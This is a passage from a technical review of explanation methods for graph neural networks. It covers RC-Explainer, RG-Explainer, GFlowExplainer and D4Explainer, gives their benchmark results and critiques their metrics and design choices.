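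### What "causal" means here

The causal claim is about interventions on the input of f. Wang and colleagues borrow the do-operator from causal inference, where do(G = G_k) means setting the input to G_k instead of waiting for such a graph to appear in the data. The effect of an edge is the difference between f's outputs with and without it. A patient in a medical trial cannot both take and not take a drug, but anyone with access to f can run it on both graphs, so the difference between the outputs is due entirely to the edge.

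This shows what changes f's output, which may have little to do with what causes mutations in bacteria. The base model in the mutagenicity experiments had an accuracy of about 80.6%, and an explanation of one of its wrong predictions can be just as causal, in this sense, as an explanation of a correct one.

Wang and colleagues sometimes confuse the two questions, as when they call the N–C bond spurious because it often accompanies a nitro group. That co-occurrence is a pattern in the data, but if f relies on N–C bonds, they affect its output and a faithful explainer should report them. The probability of 0.31 for the N–C bond alone is some evidence that f does not rely on it, but interpreting it requires a baseline, such as the probability for an empty graph. If that were 0.05, 0.31 would be a large rise.

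RC-Explainer measures the effect of adding edges to a small subgraph rather than removing them from the full graph, so its explanations are factual. It has to run f on small fragments unlike any complete molecule, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can make the estimated effects unreliable.

### Accuracy with a tenth of the edges

Wang and colleagues tested RC-Explainer on three datasets, with a different type of base model for each. Mutagenicity, which other papers call Mutag, contains 4,337 molecules. REDDIT-MULTI-5K contains 4,999 networks of discussion-forum users in five classes, with an average of 595 edges per network. From Visual Genome, they used 4,443 scene graphs, in which nodes are objects in a photograph and edges are relations such as "car on road". The task is to classify each scene as a stadium, street, farm, forest or surfing spot.

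The main measure is how often f gives the explanation the same label as the full graph when the explanation contains 10% of the edges, or about four bonds in a typical molecule and two relations in a typical scene. The paper also reports ACC-AUC, the area under the accuracy curve as the share of edges rises from 10% to 100%.

| Measure | Mutagenicity | REDDIT-MULTI-5K | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
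| Accuracy at 10%, RC-Explainer | 0.986 | 0.472 | 0.976 |
| Accuracy at 10%, best competitor | 0.868 (CXPlain) | 0.300 (PGM-Explainer) | 0.894 (Grad-CAM) |
| Accuracy at 10%, PGExplainer | 0.674 | 0.175 | 0.580 |
| ACC-AUC, RC-Explainer | 0.964 | 0.521 | 0.901 |
| ACC-AUC, best competitor | 0.899 (PGExplainer) | 0.439 (CXPlain) | 0.917 (Grad-CAM) |

CXPlain learns how much hiding an edge changes the prediction, PGM-Explainer fits a probabilistic model to random changes in the graph, and Grad-CAM uses gradients.

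RC-Explainer clearly leads at 10% on all three datasets, but on REDDIT more than half its explanations still lose the original label. The paper's text gives an ACC-AUC of 0.901 for REDDIT and calls it close to optimal, but the table gives 0.521 for REDDIT and 0.901 for Visual Genome. The text also reports a 25.51% improvement at 10% on REDDIT, whereas the table implies 57%. The appendix lists a different type of base model for REDDIT and includes settings for a dataset that isn't in the main experiments.

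RC-Explainer has an advantage on this measure because its training reward gives +1 for exactly what the measure counts. High accuracy therefore shows that the training worked, but is weaker evidence that the explanations reflect how f classifies complete graphs. For nonmutagenic molecules, the agent tends to pick bonds such as C–H, because f does not classify such fragments as mutagenic. Many other fragments without a nitro group would probably also be classified as nonmutagenic, so success on this class gives little information about why f made its prediction.

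The mutagenic examples are more convincing. In one molecule, RC-Explainer highlighted two nitro groups, while each of the other methods found at most one. It first picked one N=O bond from each group, then completed both groups. This order is curious because the stated justification for the method is the joint effect of two N=O bonds in the same group. Adding a bond from the second group apparently raised the reward more than completing the first.

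In their survey of generative explainers, Chen and colleagues found RC-Explainer slightly less faithful than Grad-CAM and occlusion on BA-2Motifs and MUTAG. Occlusion hides parts of the graph and records the change in the prediction.

### Contrastivity and the sanity check

Contrastivity tests whether explanations change with the class. Wang and colleagues ranked the edges once for the predicted class and once for each other class, then took the absolute rank correlation between the rankings. A lower score is better. RC-Explainer scored 0.306 on Visual Genome, the best of seven methods, and 0.311 on Mutagenicity, second to PGExplainer's 0.202. On REDDIT it scored 0.481 and came fourth, far behind PGM-Explainer at 0.061.

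They suggest that RC-Explainer picks edges at random once it has used up the influential ones, which could raise the correlation. But two independent random rankings of 595 edges would have an average absolute correlation of only about 0.03. The leftover edges would raise the correlation only if they came in a similar order for every class, which is possible because the classes share most of the policy network.

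The sanity check compares explanations of the trained f with explanations of an untrained network with random weights. If the rankings are similar, the explanations do not depend on what f has learned. The correlations were 0.248 on Mutagenicity, 0.309 on Visual Genome and 0.465 on REDDIT. Wang and colleagues say that RC-Explainer safely passes, but they set no threshold, and GNNExplainer's correlation on REDDIT was only 0.040. They also say that explanations depend least on training for Visual Genome, although their table shows a higher correlation for REDDIT.

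### Two failures with disconnected edges

On Visual Genome, accuracy drops steeply when the explanation grows from 10% to 20% of the edges. In Wang and colleagues' street-scene example, RC-Explainer first picks "light on road", which is almost enough to recover the prediction, and then adds another "light on road" relation from elsewhere in the picture. In their surfing example, it picks "surfboard on water" and then "footprint on sand". In both cases, the second edge shares no node with the first, so f receives two disconnected fragments, unlike the graphs it was trained on.

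The design allows this because any unused edge is a valid action, wherever it is in the graph. RC-Explainer also has no action for stopping, so it must keep adding edges until it reaches the requested size, even if every remaining edge makes the explanation worse. Scoring every unused edge at each step is slow on large graphs, taking 23.8 seconds per graph on REDDIT.

### RG-Explainer: connected subgraphs and a learned stop

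*Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed RG-Explainer, which avoids both problems. It grows a subgraph outwards from one node and learns when to stop.

To explain the label of a single node, the method starts from that node. To explain the label of a whole graph, it must first choose a starting node. A component called the seed locator scores every node using f's vectors for the node and the graph, and learns to give high scores to nodes from which a good explanation can be grown. Training alternates between the seed locator and the part that grows the subgraph.

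At each step, the policy chooses either a node that neighbours the current subgraph or a STOP action, so the subgraph is always connected. It scores STOP using a weighted average of the vectors of all the nodes in and next to the subgraph. A step limit ends the process if the policy fails to stop.

Shan and colleagues give a reward only when the subgraph is complete. The reward is the negative of a loss that combines the cross-entropy with penalties for size, for distance from the starting node, and for changing that node's vector too much. They argue that scoring every intermediate subgraph by the same loss could lead to worse results. To judge an early choice, they let the current policy finish the subgraph several times from that point and average the final rewards. This way, an atom that helps only when paired with a later one can still get credit for the pair.

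They compared explanation AUC using base models and settings from the PGExplainer replication study by Holdijk and colleagues.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RG-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.742 | 0.999 | 0.985 |
| BA-Community | 0.708 | 0.825 | 0.919 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.540 | 0.760 | 0.787 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.927 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.499 | 0.133 | 0.657 |
| Mutag | 0.606 | 0.847 | 0.873 |

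RG-Explainer leads on five of the six datasets, and its gain is most convincing on Tree-Grid. Its leads on Tree-Cycles and Mutag are smaller than the spread between runs. On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer's 0.133 is far below chance, which means it consistently ranked motif edges near the bottom. Luo, Zhao and colleagues, who also used the replication code, got 0.566 for PGExplainer on that dataset, so the size of RG-Explainer's advantage there is uncertain.

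RG-Explainer depends heavily on its starting node. The seed locator picked a node inside the motif for about 84% of Mutag graphs but only about 66% of BA-2Motifs graphs. When RG-Explainer starts outside the motif, it has to include nodes that aren't part of the motif, and it may stop before reaching the motif.

RG-Explainer also generally beat PGExplainer on graphs and nodes left out of training. On Tree-Grid, it had a large lead even when both were trained on only 10% of the instances.

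RG-Explainer returns only connected subgraphs. If f relies on two nitro groups at opposite ends of a molecule, RG-Explainer can return both only by including the atoms between them. RC-Explainer can return the two groups alone, but f may not make reliable predictions on disconnected fragments.

### Another method called RCExplainer

The name "RCExplainer" can refer to two unrelated methods. Chen and colleagues use it for the reinforcement-learning method. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues had already given the name to their own method in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), and the survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) uses it for that method. The hyphen in "RC-Explainer" is a clue to which method a paper means, but readers need to check the citation to be sure.

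The method from Bajaj and colleagues looks for a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, without using reinforcement learning. It aims to find rules that f applies across many graphs, so that noise in a single graph has less influence on the explanation.

After its message-passing layers, f represents each graph as a single vector. If the remaining layers use piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, flat boundaries divide the space of these vectors into regions, and f gives every graph in a region the same label. There are too many boundaries to list, so the method samples graphs and computes one boundary from each. For each class, it then selects boundaries one at a time, preferring those that exclude many graphs of other classes and few of that class. The selected boundaries enclose a region that covers many graphs with the same predicted label. The method sets those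 graphs aside and repeats the search until it has covered the whole class.

An MLP like PGExplainer's then learns to assign each edge a probability M. One loss term encourages the graph weighted by M to stay on the same side of every boundary as the original graph. Another encourages the graph weighted by 1 − M, which represents what remains without the explanation, to cross at least one boundary. The loss also includes size and entropy penalties like GNNExplainer's. The explanation consists of the edges with probabilities above 0.5.

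Bajaj and colleagues report that their method had the highest remove score at every sparsity they tested on Mutagenicity, BA-2Motifs and another molecular dataset, NCI1. A version that used f's class probabilities instead of the boundaries did significantly worse, which supports the idea of shared regions. They removed edges by blocking all messages along them, whereas the original SubgraphX evaluation only set node features to zero. SubgraphX's score dropped significantly under the stricter test.

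To test robustness, they added noise to graphs without changing f's prediction and checked whether the top eight edges stayed the same. Their method was the most stable on all the datasets, although PGExplainer was comparable on Mutagenicity, which they attribute to the many structures its molecules share, such as carbon rings. The method is narrower in scope than a general counterfactual explainer because it only removes edges and never adds them or changes node features.

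### Later sequential explainers

*CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of RC-Explainer's search. It starts from the full graph and removes one edge at a time, looking for edges whose removal barely affects the prediction. It keeps the +1 or −1 reward for the label, but its training also counts later rewards, so an early choice gets credit for its consequences. Early in the search, f receives nearly complete graphs instead of isolated bonds.

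The CastX paper criticises RC-Explainer and the more recent CiRLExplainer (2025) because an effect measured on one graph can be a fluke. CastX creates variants of the graph by randomly adding or removing edges while keeping it connected and preserving how many neighbours nodes tend to have. It averages the effect of removing an edge over these variants and penalises effects that vary a lot. In the paper's example, a carbon–carbon bond has an effect of 0.35 in a single molecule but only 0.03 on average.

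Averaging helps less when the variants are similar. If the effects in different variants have a correlation of ρ, the formula in the paper gives the average over n variants a variance of

σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n

where σ² is the variance of a single effect. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 45%, and no number of variants can reduce it by more than half. The averages also describe f's behaviour on a family of altered molecules, which may differ from its behaviour on the molecule that the user asked about.

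Finally, CastX runs a significance test on each edge. It runs f on every variant with and without the edge, shuffles the two sets of results together many times, and checks how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones. It keeps the edge if this happens less than 10% of the time. For the carbon–carbon bond, it happens 50% of the time, so CastX drops the bond. With 28 irrelevant bonds, a test that wrongly keeps 10% of them would leave about three in the explanation. The shuffling doesn't keep results from the same variant paired, which should reduce such errors but also makes small, consistent effects harder to detect.

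Other recent methods also treat edges as dependent on one another but don't use the same kind of agent. *GRExplainer* (2025) explains networks for graphs that change over time. One recurrent network adds nodes in sequence, and a second predicts each new node's connections using a memory of the structure built so far. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) repeats the objection to scoring edges separately but does not use reinforcement learning. In *Self-Interpretable Subgraph Neural Network with Deep Reinforcement Walk Exploration*, Huang and Kasai (2026) build a learned search for subgraphs into the classifier, which makes the network self-explaining. They report higher accuracy than leading graph neural networks.

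## GFlowExplainer: sampling subgraphs in proportion to their reward

RC-Explainer and RG-Explainer train a policy to maximize reward, so when a molecule has several good explanations, they may return the same one every time. GFlowExplainer instead samples subgraphs in proportion to their reward, so a subgraph with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) based it on generative flow networks (GFlowNets) in *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks*. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced GFlowNets for drug discovery in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. In drug discovery, a computer's score for a molecule is only a rough guide, so chemists want a varied batch of good candidates to test.

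### Flows through partly built subgraphs

A GFlowNet builds an object in steps. Each partly built object is a state, and each action leads to a larger one. A finished object x has a positive reward R(x), and an unfinished one has none. One can picture the states as junctions in a network of water pipes. Water enters at the starting state s_0, runs through the pipes and leaves at the finished objects. F(s → s′) is the flow along one pipe, and F(s) is the total flow through a state. At every state s′ except the start, inflow must equal outflow plus reward:

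Σ F(s → s′) = R(s′) + Σ F(s′ → s″)

The left side runs over all parents of s′, the states that lead to s′ in a single action. The right side runs over all states that can follow s′.

To generate an object, the network takes each action with probability F(s → s′)/F(s). Bengio and colleagues prove by induction that it then passes through a state s with probability F(s)/F(s_0). This holds at the start, where the probability is 1. If it holds for every parent of s′, the probability of reaching s′ is

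Σ [F(s)/F(s_0)] × [F(s → s′)/F(s)] = Σ F(s → s′)/F(s_0) = F(s′)/F(s_0)

All the flow into a finished object x leaves as reward, so the probability of sampling x is R(x)/F(s_0). These probabilities sum to 1, so F(s_0) is the total reward of all finished objects.

In the earlier molecule with two nitro groups, either group's two nitrogen–oxygen bonds are enough for the prediction. Suppose an explanation consists of two of these four bonds, with a reward of 1 for a complete group and almost 0 for a mixed pair. The total flow is then about 2. About 0.5 flows to each single bond, and almost all of it continues to the pair that completes the bond's group. Each complete group therefore receives about 0.5 from each of its two parents, which matches its reward of 1. The policy picks one of the four bonds with equal probability, almost always adds its partner next, and returns each group about half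 the time.

Each group has two parents because its bonds can be added in either order. Bengio and colleagues show that a method that treats different orders as different objects samples x with probability proportional to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of orders that produce x. For example, if five-atom subgraphs are grown outwards from one atom, a star with that atom at its centre can be built in 24 orders, while a chain with the atom at one end can be built in only one. At equal rewards, the method would sample the star 24 times as often. A flow network avoids this by adding up the inflow from all parents.

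A neural network estimates the flows. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the flow rule at the states sampled during training. Bengio and colleagues compare the logarithms of the two sides, because flows near the start can be exponentially larger than flows near the end.

### Growing a subgraph from one node

In GFlowExplainer, a state is a connected subgraph, and an action adds one neighbouring node. Like RG-Explainer, the method starts from the node whose label it explains, or from a node that a seed locator picks if the label belongs to a whole graph. The policy can also stop adding nodes, and the published settings limit the subgraph to 20 nodes.

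The reward is exp(−L), where L is the cross-entropy between f's prediction on the subgraph and its prediction on the full graph. If the target is just the predicted label, the reward equals the probability f assigns to that label on the subgraph. For example, if f assigns the label a probability of 0.90 when given only a nitro group, that group's reward is 0.90. The formula printed in the paper omits the minus sign, which would give worse subgraphs higher rewards, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.

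The flow rule requires finding every parent of a subgraph. Removing a node gives a valid parent only if the remaining nodes stay connected and still include the starting node. In a chain of three atoms with the starting node at one end, only the atom at the other end can be removed. A node whose removal would split the subgraph is called a cut vertex. The standard way to find cut vertices examines all the subgraph's nodes and edges at every step. Li and colleagues instead keep a table of cut vertices and update it using only the new node's edges. When they ignored the connectivity requirement on BA-Shapes, training still converged, but to a higher loss.

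### Two motifs and three kinds of explainer

For the molecule with two nitro groups, a reward maximiser can return the same group every time, because alternating would not increase its reward, while a flow network can return each group half the time.

An explainer with independent edge probabilities, such as PGExplainer, can't do this. If every probability is 1/2, each group appears alone in one sample in 16, and nine samples in 16 contain no complete group. Other probabilities don't help. Multiplying the probability that the first group appears alone by the probability that the second does gives a product with a factor p(1 − p) for each of the four bonds. Each factor is at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/256. If the two groups are equally likely to appear alone, each therefore does so in at most one sample in 16.

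PGExplainer has another difficulty with graphs that contain several motifs. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2023) trace it to PGExplainer's limited view of the graph in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*. Each edge's score depends only on the part of the graph within as many steps of that edge as f has layers. If two motifs are further apart than that, the scores in one can't reflect whether the other is present, so PGExplainer has no basis for keeping just one. They prove that explainers with such a limited view are suboptimal when several distant motifs can each produce the label, and give the NO2 and NH2 groups in Mutag as a real example.

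GFlowExplainer may also fail on the two-group example, because every subgraph it samples must contain the starting node. If the locator picks an atom in one nitro group, the other group can appear only together with that atom and the atoms in between. GFlowExplainer samples in proportion to reward only among subgraphs that contain the chosen starting node. To return each group alone half the time, it would also have to draw the starting node at random, but Li and colleagues train the locator to identify the most influential node.

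### What the sampling frequencies mean

A distribution is more informative than a single best subgraph when quite different subgraphs are each enough for the prediction. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough. A chemist who sees only one of them might expect the output of f to change once that group is removed. If both groups appear among the samples, the chemist can see that the output may not change.

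How often each group appears is harder to interpret. Suppose f gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 on one group and 0.90 on the other. If these probabilities are the rewards and there are no other candidates, the first group makes up 51% of samples. Bengio and colleagues suggest raising the reward to a power β to make a sampler more selective, and used β = 4 in one of their molecule experiments. At β = 32, the first group would make up 85% of samples. The molecule and f are the same in both cases, so the percentages don't measure how much f relies on each group.

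Near-copies of an explanation also affect the sampling frequencies. A nitro group plus one neighbouring bond may preserve the prediction as well as the group alone. Suppose an explanation can have up to three bonds, one group has four neighbouring bonds and the other has one, and all these versions have equal rewards. The first group then accounts for five of the seven explanations, or 71% of samples, because it has more neighbours. GFlowExplainer's reward doesn't penalise size, so nothing discourages such additions below the 20-node limit.

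Sampling can also return mostly mediocre subgraphs when they far outnumber good ones. If one subgraph has a reward of 0.95 and 1,000 others have 0.40 each, the good one appears about once in 420 samples. Raising each reward to the power β = 16 would make it appear 99.9% of the time, but GFlowExplainer's reward formula has no such exponent.

### Results on familiar and unseen instances

Li and colleagues compared methods by explanation AUC on six datasets, using base models from Holdijk and colleagues' replication study of PGExplainer. They averaged the results over ten random seeds. DEGREE, one of the competing methods, splits f's output into contributions from groups of nodes.

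| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | DEGREE | RG-Explainer | GFlowExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.742 | 0.974 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.708 | 0.884 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.938 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.540 | 0.574 | 0.902 | 0.787 | 0.964 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.714 | 0.673 | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.982 |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.499 | 0.133 | 0.755 | 0.615 | 0.854 |
| Mutag | 0.498 | 0.843 | 0.773 | 0.832 | 0.882 |

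GFlowExplainer leads on five datasets and comes second to DEGREE on BA-Community. Its leads on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid look reliable. On BA-2Motifs, its 10-point lead over DEGREE is smaller than DEGREE's spread of 13.5 points between runs. PGExplainer's score there is the same implausible 0.133 that appears in the RG-Explainer paper.

GFlowExplainer's lead on Mutag is doubtful. PGExplainer is only 4 points behind, with a spread of 8 points, and Shan and colleagues originally reported 0.873 for RG-Explainer, almost as high as GFlowExplainer's 0.882. A separate test checked whether the first few nodes added belong to the motif. GFlowExplainer scored 0.99 on BA-Shapes and 0.94 on BA-Community, about the same as SubgraphX's 0.99 and 0.93.

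For the inductive test, Li and colleagues trained on 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the instances and tested on the rest, averaging five runs. On BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, GFlowExplainer did well with 10%, and more training data made little difference. RG-Explainer was less stable, and in some runs its AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.5. On Tree-Grid, RG-Explainer without its pre-training stayed at an AUC of 0.5 regardless of how much data it had. On Mutag, both full methods did well.

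One version of GFlowExplainer treats each order of adding nodes as a separate object, so every state has one parent. On Tree-Grid, this version's results depended much more on the amount of training data than the standard version's did, which supports combining the orders. But the inductive test leaves out PGExplainer, the most obvious competitor for explaining unseen graphs. The unseen synthetic instances also contain familiar motifs, a weakness shared with PGExplainer's original test.

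### Training cost

On Mutag, GFlowExplainer takes 12 seconds per epoch, so the published 100 epochs take about 20 minutes. RG-Explainer needs 49 minutes of pre-training on the same dataset, then 28 seconds per epoch for its main training. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the flow rule, which connects the different orders of building a subgraph. RG-Explainer has to learn about these orders during pre-training.

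PGExplainer is much cheaper, with a training time of under a minute on Mutag, though on different hardware.

A trained GFlowExplainer explains a Mutag molecule in 7 milliseconds, compared with 9 for RG-Explainer, 14 for PGExplainer and 16 for GNNExplainer. Saving 9 milliseconds per molecule over GNNExplainer would make up for 20 minutes of training only after about 133,000 molecules, far more than the 4,337 in Mutag. If GNNExplainer instead took the 410 milliseconds that Luo and colleagues measured, about 3,000 molecules would be enough. Whether training GFlowExplainer saves time therefore depends heavily on how fast the per-instance explainer runs.

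A popular alternative loss, trajectory balance, did not work here. It checks one whole building sequence at a time and needs an estimate of the total reward, F(s_0), which in GFlowExplainer differs for each starting node. On BA-Shapes, the flow rule gave an AUC of 0.99. Trajectory balance gave 0.5 to 0.6 with a single constant for all starting nodes, and 0.5 to 0.8 with a small network that estimated the total from the starting node's features. Li and colleagues suspect that the small network failed because most nodes in such datasets have identical features, so it gives them all the same total.

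### Diversity went unmeasured

Li and colleagues report AUC, accuracy and, for BA-Shapes, fidelity. They don't count how many different subgraphs the method returns for one input, or check that it samples them in proportion to their rewards. AUC measures neither, because a method that returned the same correct motif every time would get a perfect score. Each instance in the five synthetic datasets has only one correct motif, so there is little variety to find.

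Bengio and colleagues measured diversity for generated drug molecules. Among the top 1,000 samples, the average similarity between pairs (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.44 for the GFlowNet and 0.62 for a reinforcement-learning method. On a small artificial problem, they could also compare the sampled distribution with the exact target and found a close match.

That result may not carry over to explanations. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) notes that training with trajectory balance can concentrate on a few solutions that are easy to reach. In *When do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (2025), da Silva, Alves and colleagues show that when a graph neural network estimates the flows, the limits on what it can represent restrict which distributions over graphs the GFlowNet can learn. They propose a practical measure of how well a GFlowNet matches its target, which could be used to test GFlowExplainer.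 *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the training loss to the mismatch with the target distribution, so a low loss can at least be informative.

### Other flow-network explainers

*XInsight* (Laird, Madushanka and colleagues, 2023) uses a GFlowNet for model-level explanations. It builds whole graphs from scratch and rewards those that f places in a chosen class. For a base model trained on 188 compounds labelled by mutagenicity, the generated compounds formed clusters that differed in lipophilicity (how readily they dissolve in fats), which is known to correlate with mutagenicity. A single highest-scoring graph could not have shown this pattern. However, the clusters describe how the samples vary and are weaker evidence of what f relies on. Laird and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to evaluate a distribution of model-level explanations.

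CF-GFNExplainer, from *Learning Counterfactual Explanation of Graph Neural Networks via Generative Flow Network* (2024), looks for counterfactual explanations by removing whole edges one at a time, so f receives the same kind of graph during training as in the final explanation. Many other counterfactual methods optimise fractional edge weights and then round them, which can change f's prediction. CF-GFNExplainer samples several removal sequences to get different counterfactuals, and the paper evaluates their diversity as well as their validity.

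*CounterFlowNet* (2026) applies the idea to data made up of separate features instead of graphs. Its reward combines several aims, including changing the prediction, altering few features and producing a plausible result. In tests on eight datasets, it balanced these aims and diversity better than competing methods.

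## D4Explainer: generating counterfactual graphs by diffusion

D4Explainer produces counterfactual explanations, which are graphs that are close to the input but that f labels differently. Most counterfactual explainers only delete edges. *D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a diffusion model that can also add edges, to produce counterfactual graphs that resemble f's training data. With a small change to the training loss, the same design generates model-level explanations.

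### A label that flips without a cycle

In Tree-Cycle, f labels each node as part of a tree or part of a cycle. CF-GNNExplainer, a per-instance method, learns which edges to delete to change a label. To explain a tree node, it cuts the edges between that node and its neighbours. The resulting graph looks nothing like a cycle, but f can still label the node "cycle" with high probability. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the graph being out of distribution. A node without neighbours receives no messages, so f's output for it may mean little. D4Explainer instead adds the edges that complete a cycle.

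Both graphs are counterfactual explanations by definition. The first shows that f can misclassify an isolated node as part of a cycle, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know what f treats as a cycle in ordinary graphs.

Added edges can also help users decide what to check. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a network of known drug interactions, which is never complete. Suppose a model predicts that drugs A and B are safe together, but would predict a risk of hypersensitivity if A also interacted with C. A doctor whose patient already takes C has a reason to investigate. An explainer that only deletes edges could not find this counterfactual.

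*CLEAR* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier generative explainer, can add edges and change node features. It uses a variational autoencoder. The encoder turns the input graph and the desired label into a distribution over vectors, and the decoder turns a vector drawn from that distribution into edge probabilities and new node features. The training loss penalises distance from the input graph, failure to get the desired label, and divergence of the vector distribution from a Gaussian prior. Drawing several vectors gives several counterfactuals for the same graph.

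On a set of molecules with simulated labels, 98% of CLEAR's counterfactuals got the desired label, compared with 54% for CF-GNNExplainer. CLEAR's lead may come largely from its ability to change node features, because it was only 1 to 4 points ahead on the other two datasets. CLEAR was also faster, at 0.01 seconds per counterfactual compared with 22 to 28 seconds.

### Adding noise to a graph

A diffusion model gradually adds noise to training examples until only noise is left, and trains a network to recover the originals so that it can generate new data from noise. Earlier diffusion models for graphs added Gaussian noise to the adjacency matrix, which turned its ones and zeros into fractions. Haefeli, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Graphs Benefit From Discrete State Spaces*, instead flipped entries between 0 and 1, so that every noisy version is still a graph.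 Their model needed 32 denoising steps instead of 1,000 and generated more realistic graphs. D4Explainer adds noise in the same way.

At step t, each pair of nodes changes state with probability β_t. An edge disappears, or a missing edge appears. The probability that a pair's state after t steps differs from its original state is

β̄_t = 1/2 − 1/2 × (1 − 2β_1)(1 − 2β_2)…(1 − 2β_t)

Suppose β is 0.1 at every step. After one step, a bond is still present with probability 0.90. After two steps the probability is 0.82, because the bond may have survived both steps (0.81) or vanished and come back (0.01). After ten steps it is 0.55, and it approaches 0.5 from there. After enough steps, any pair of nodes is about equally likely to be bonded or not, whatever the original graph looked like.

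The noise also affects pairs without an edge, so it quickly makes sparse graphs denser. A molecule with 30 atoms and 30 bonds has 405 unbonded pairs. At β̄ = 0.1, it loses 3 bonds on average and gains about 40 false ones.

### The denoising network

The denoising network receives the noisy adjacency matrix, the original graph's node features and the noise level. It returns an edge probability for every pair of nodes. During training, D4Explainer turns these probabilities into edges by relaxed Bernoulli sampling, as PGExplainer does.

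To explain a new graph, D4Explainer adds noise to it, runs its denoising network once, and includes each edge with the probability the network predicts. Different noise can produce a different counterfactual. Users can also average the probabilities over several noisy versions of the graph.

Diffusion models usually remove noise over many steps, and each step can correct errors from the previous one. D4Explainer's counterfactual mode uses only one step, so it works more like a denoising autoencoder. It also samples each edge independently given the noisy graph, so, like PGExplainer, it can mix parts of two alternative explanations.

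### The two losses

The training loss has two parts:

minimise over θ: L_dist + α L_cf

L_cf = average of −log(1 − P(y | G̃))

L_dist = average of Σ (1 − 2β̄_t + 1/T) × (−log p_θ(G | G_t))

Here y is the label f gives the input graph G, G̃ is the generated graph, and G_t is G after t steps of noise. The sum runs over all T steps. The counterfactual loss L_cf is low when f no longer assigns the label y. If f still gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.95 on the generated molecule, L_cf is 3.00 nats, and if the probability is 0.10, L_cf is 0.11 nats. The distribution loss L_dist is the cross-entropy between the network's edge probabilities and the edges of G.

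The two losses conflict because a perfect copy of G keeps its label. The weight α balances them, and its best value ranged from 0.001 on Mutag to 0.1 on Tree-Cycle. A user would therefore have to tune it for a new dataset.

In their survey of generative explainers, Chen and colleagues also give a factual version. The network outputs a subgraph G_e that f should give the same label as G. A second term keeps the rest of the graph, G minus G_e, close to G, which forces G_e to be small.

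### Close to the input or typical of the data?

Chen and colleagues say that L_dist keeps counterfactuals both close to the input graph G and within the data distribution. But the loss compares the output only with G, so it can favour an unrealistic graph over a realistic one that differs more from G. For example, if G is a molecule with a nitro group on a carbon ring, bonding one of its hydrogens to a second atom changes one pair of atoms and gives an impossible molecule. Moving the nitro group to the next carbon in the ring gives an ordinary molecule, but it changes four pairs because a hydrogen has to move the other way. If the network gives each changed pair a probability of 0.99 of being in its new state, the impossible molecule adds 4.6 nats to the cross-entropy and the ordinary one adds 18.4.

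Training with L_dist still makes the network learn something about the dataset. At β̄ = 0.1, the network has to tell 27 surviving bonds from about 40 false ones, which it can do only by learning regularities such as hydrogen's single bond. At β̄ = 0.5, the noisy graph contains no information about G, so the best prediction depends on the node features and on what is typical of the dataset. As noise increases, reducing the loss depends more on knowledge of the dataset and less on copying the noisy graph.

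The weight 1 − 2β̄_t + 1/T favors the easier denoising tasks at earlier steps, although Chen and colleagues say twice that it gives priority to the harder ones at later steps. With T = 50, the weight is 1.02 without noise, 0.52 at β̄ = 0.25 and 0.02 at full noise (β̄ = 0.5). Haefeli and colleagues, who used the same weight earlier, correctly say that it favors less noisy samples. D4Explainer draws β̄ uniformly between 0 and 0.5, so about three quarters of the total weight falls on the less noisy half of that range. If the code follows the formula, training mainly emphasizes staying close to the input.

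### Counterfactual accuracy and fidelity

Chen and colleagues tested D4Explainer on four node-classification and four graph-classification datasets. They measured counterfactual accuracy, the share of generated graphs that f labels differently from the input, and fidelity, defined here as the drop in the probability of the original label. Both depend on how many edges an explainer may change, so they report the area under each metric's curve as the number of added and deleted edges rises from 0% to 30% of the original total. The maximum area is 1.

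| Dataset | Accuracy, CF-GNNExplainer | Accuracy, D4Explainer | Fidelity, CF-GNNExplainer | Fidelity, D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.773 | 0.838 | 0.728 | 0.828 |
| Tree-Cycle | 0.812 | 0.917 | 0.718 | 0.862 |
| Tree-Grids | 0.537 | 0.905 | 0.527 | 0.832 |
| Cornell | 0.328 | 0.623 | 0.297 | 0.559 |
| BA-3Motif | 0.302 | 0.912 | 0.304 | 0.922 |
| Mutag | 0.797 | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.675 |
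| BBBP | 0.623 | 0.781 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| NCI1 | 0.715 | 0.737 | 0.674 | 0.690 |

Cornell is a network of university web pages, BBBP and NCI1 contain molecules, and each BA-3Motif graph contains a house, a cycle or a grid. D4Explainer performs best on every dataset except Mutag, where CF-GNNExplainer does better on both measures, possibly because removing a nitro group is often enough to change a prediction of "mutagenic", so the ability to add bonds helps less.

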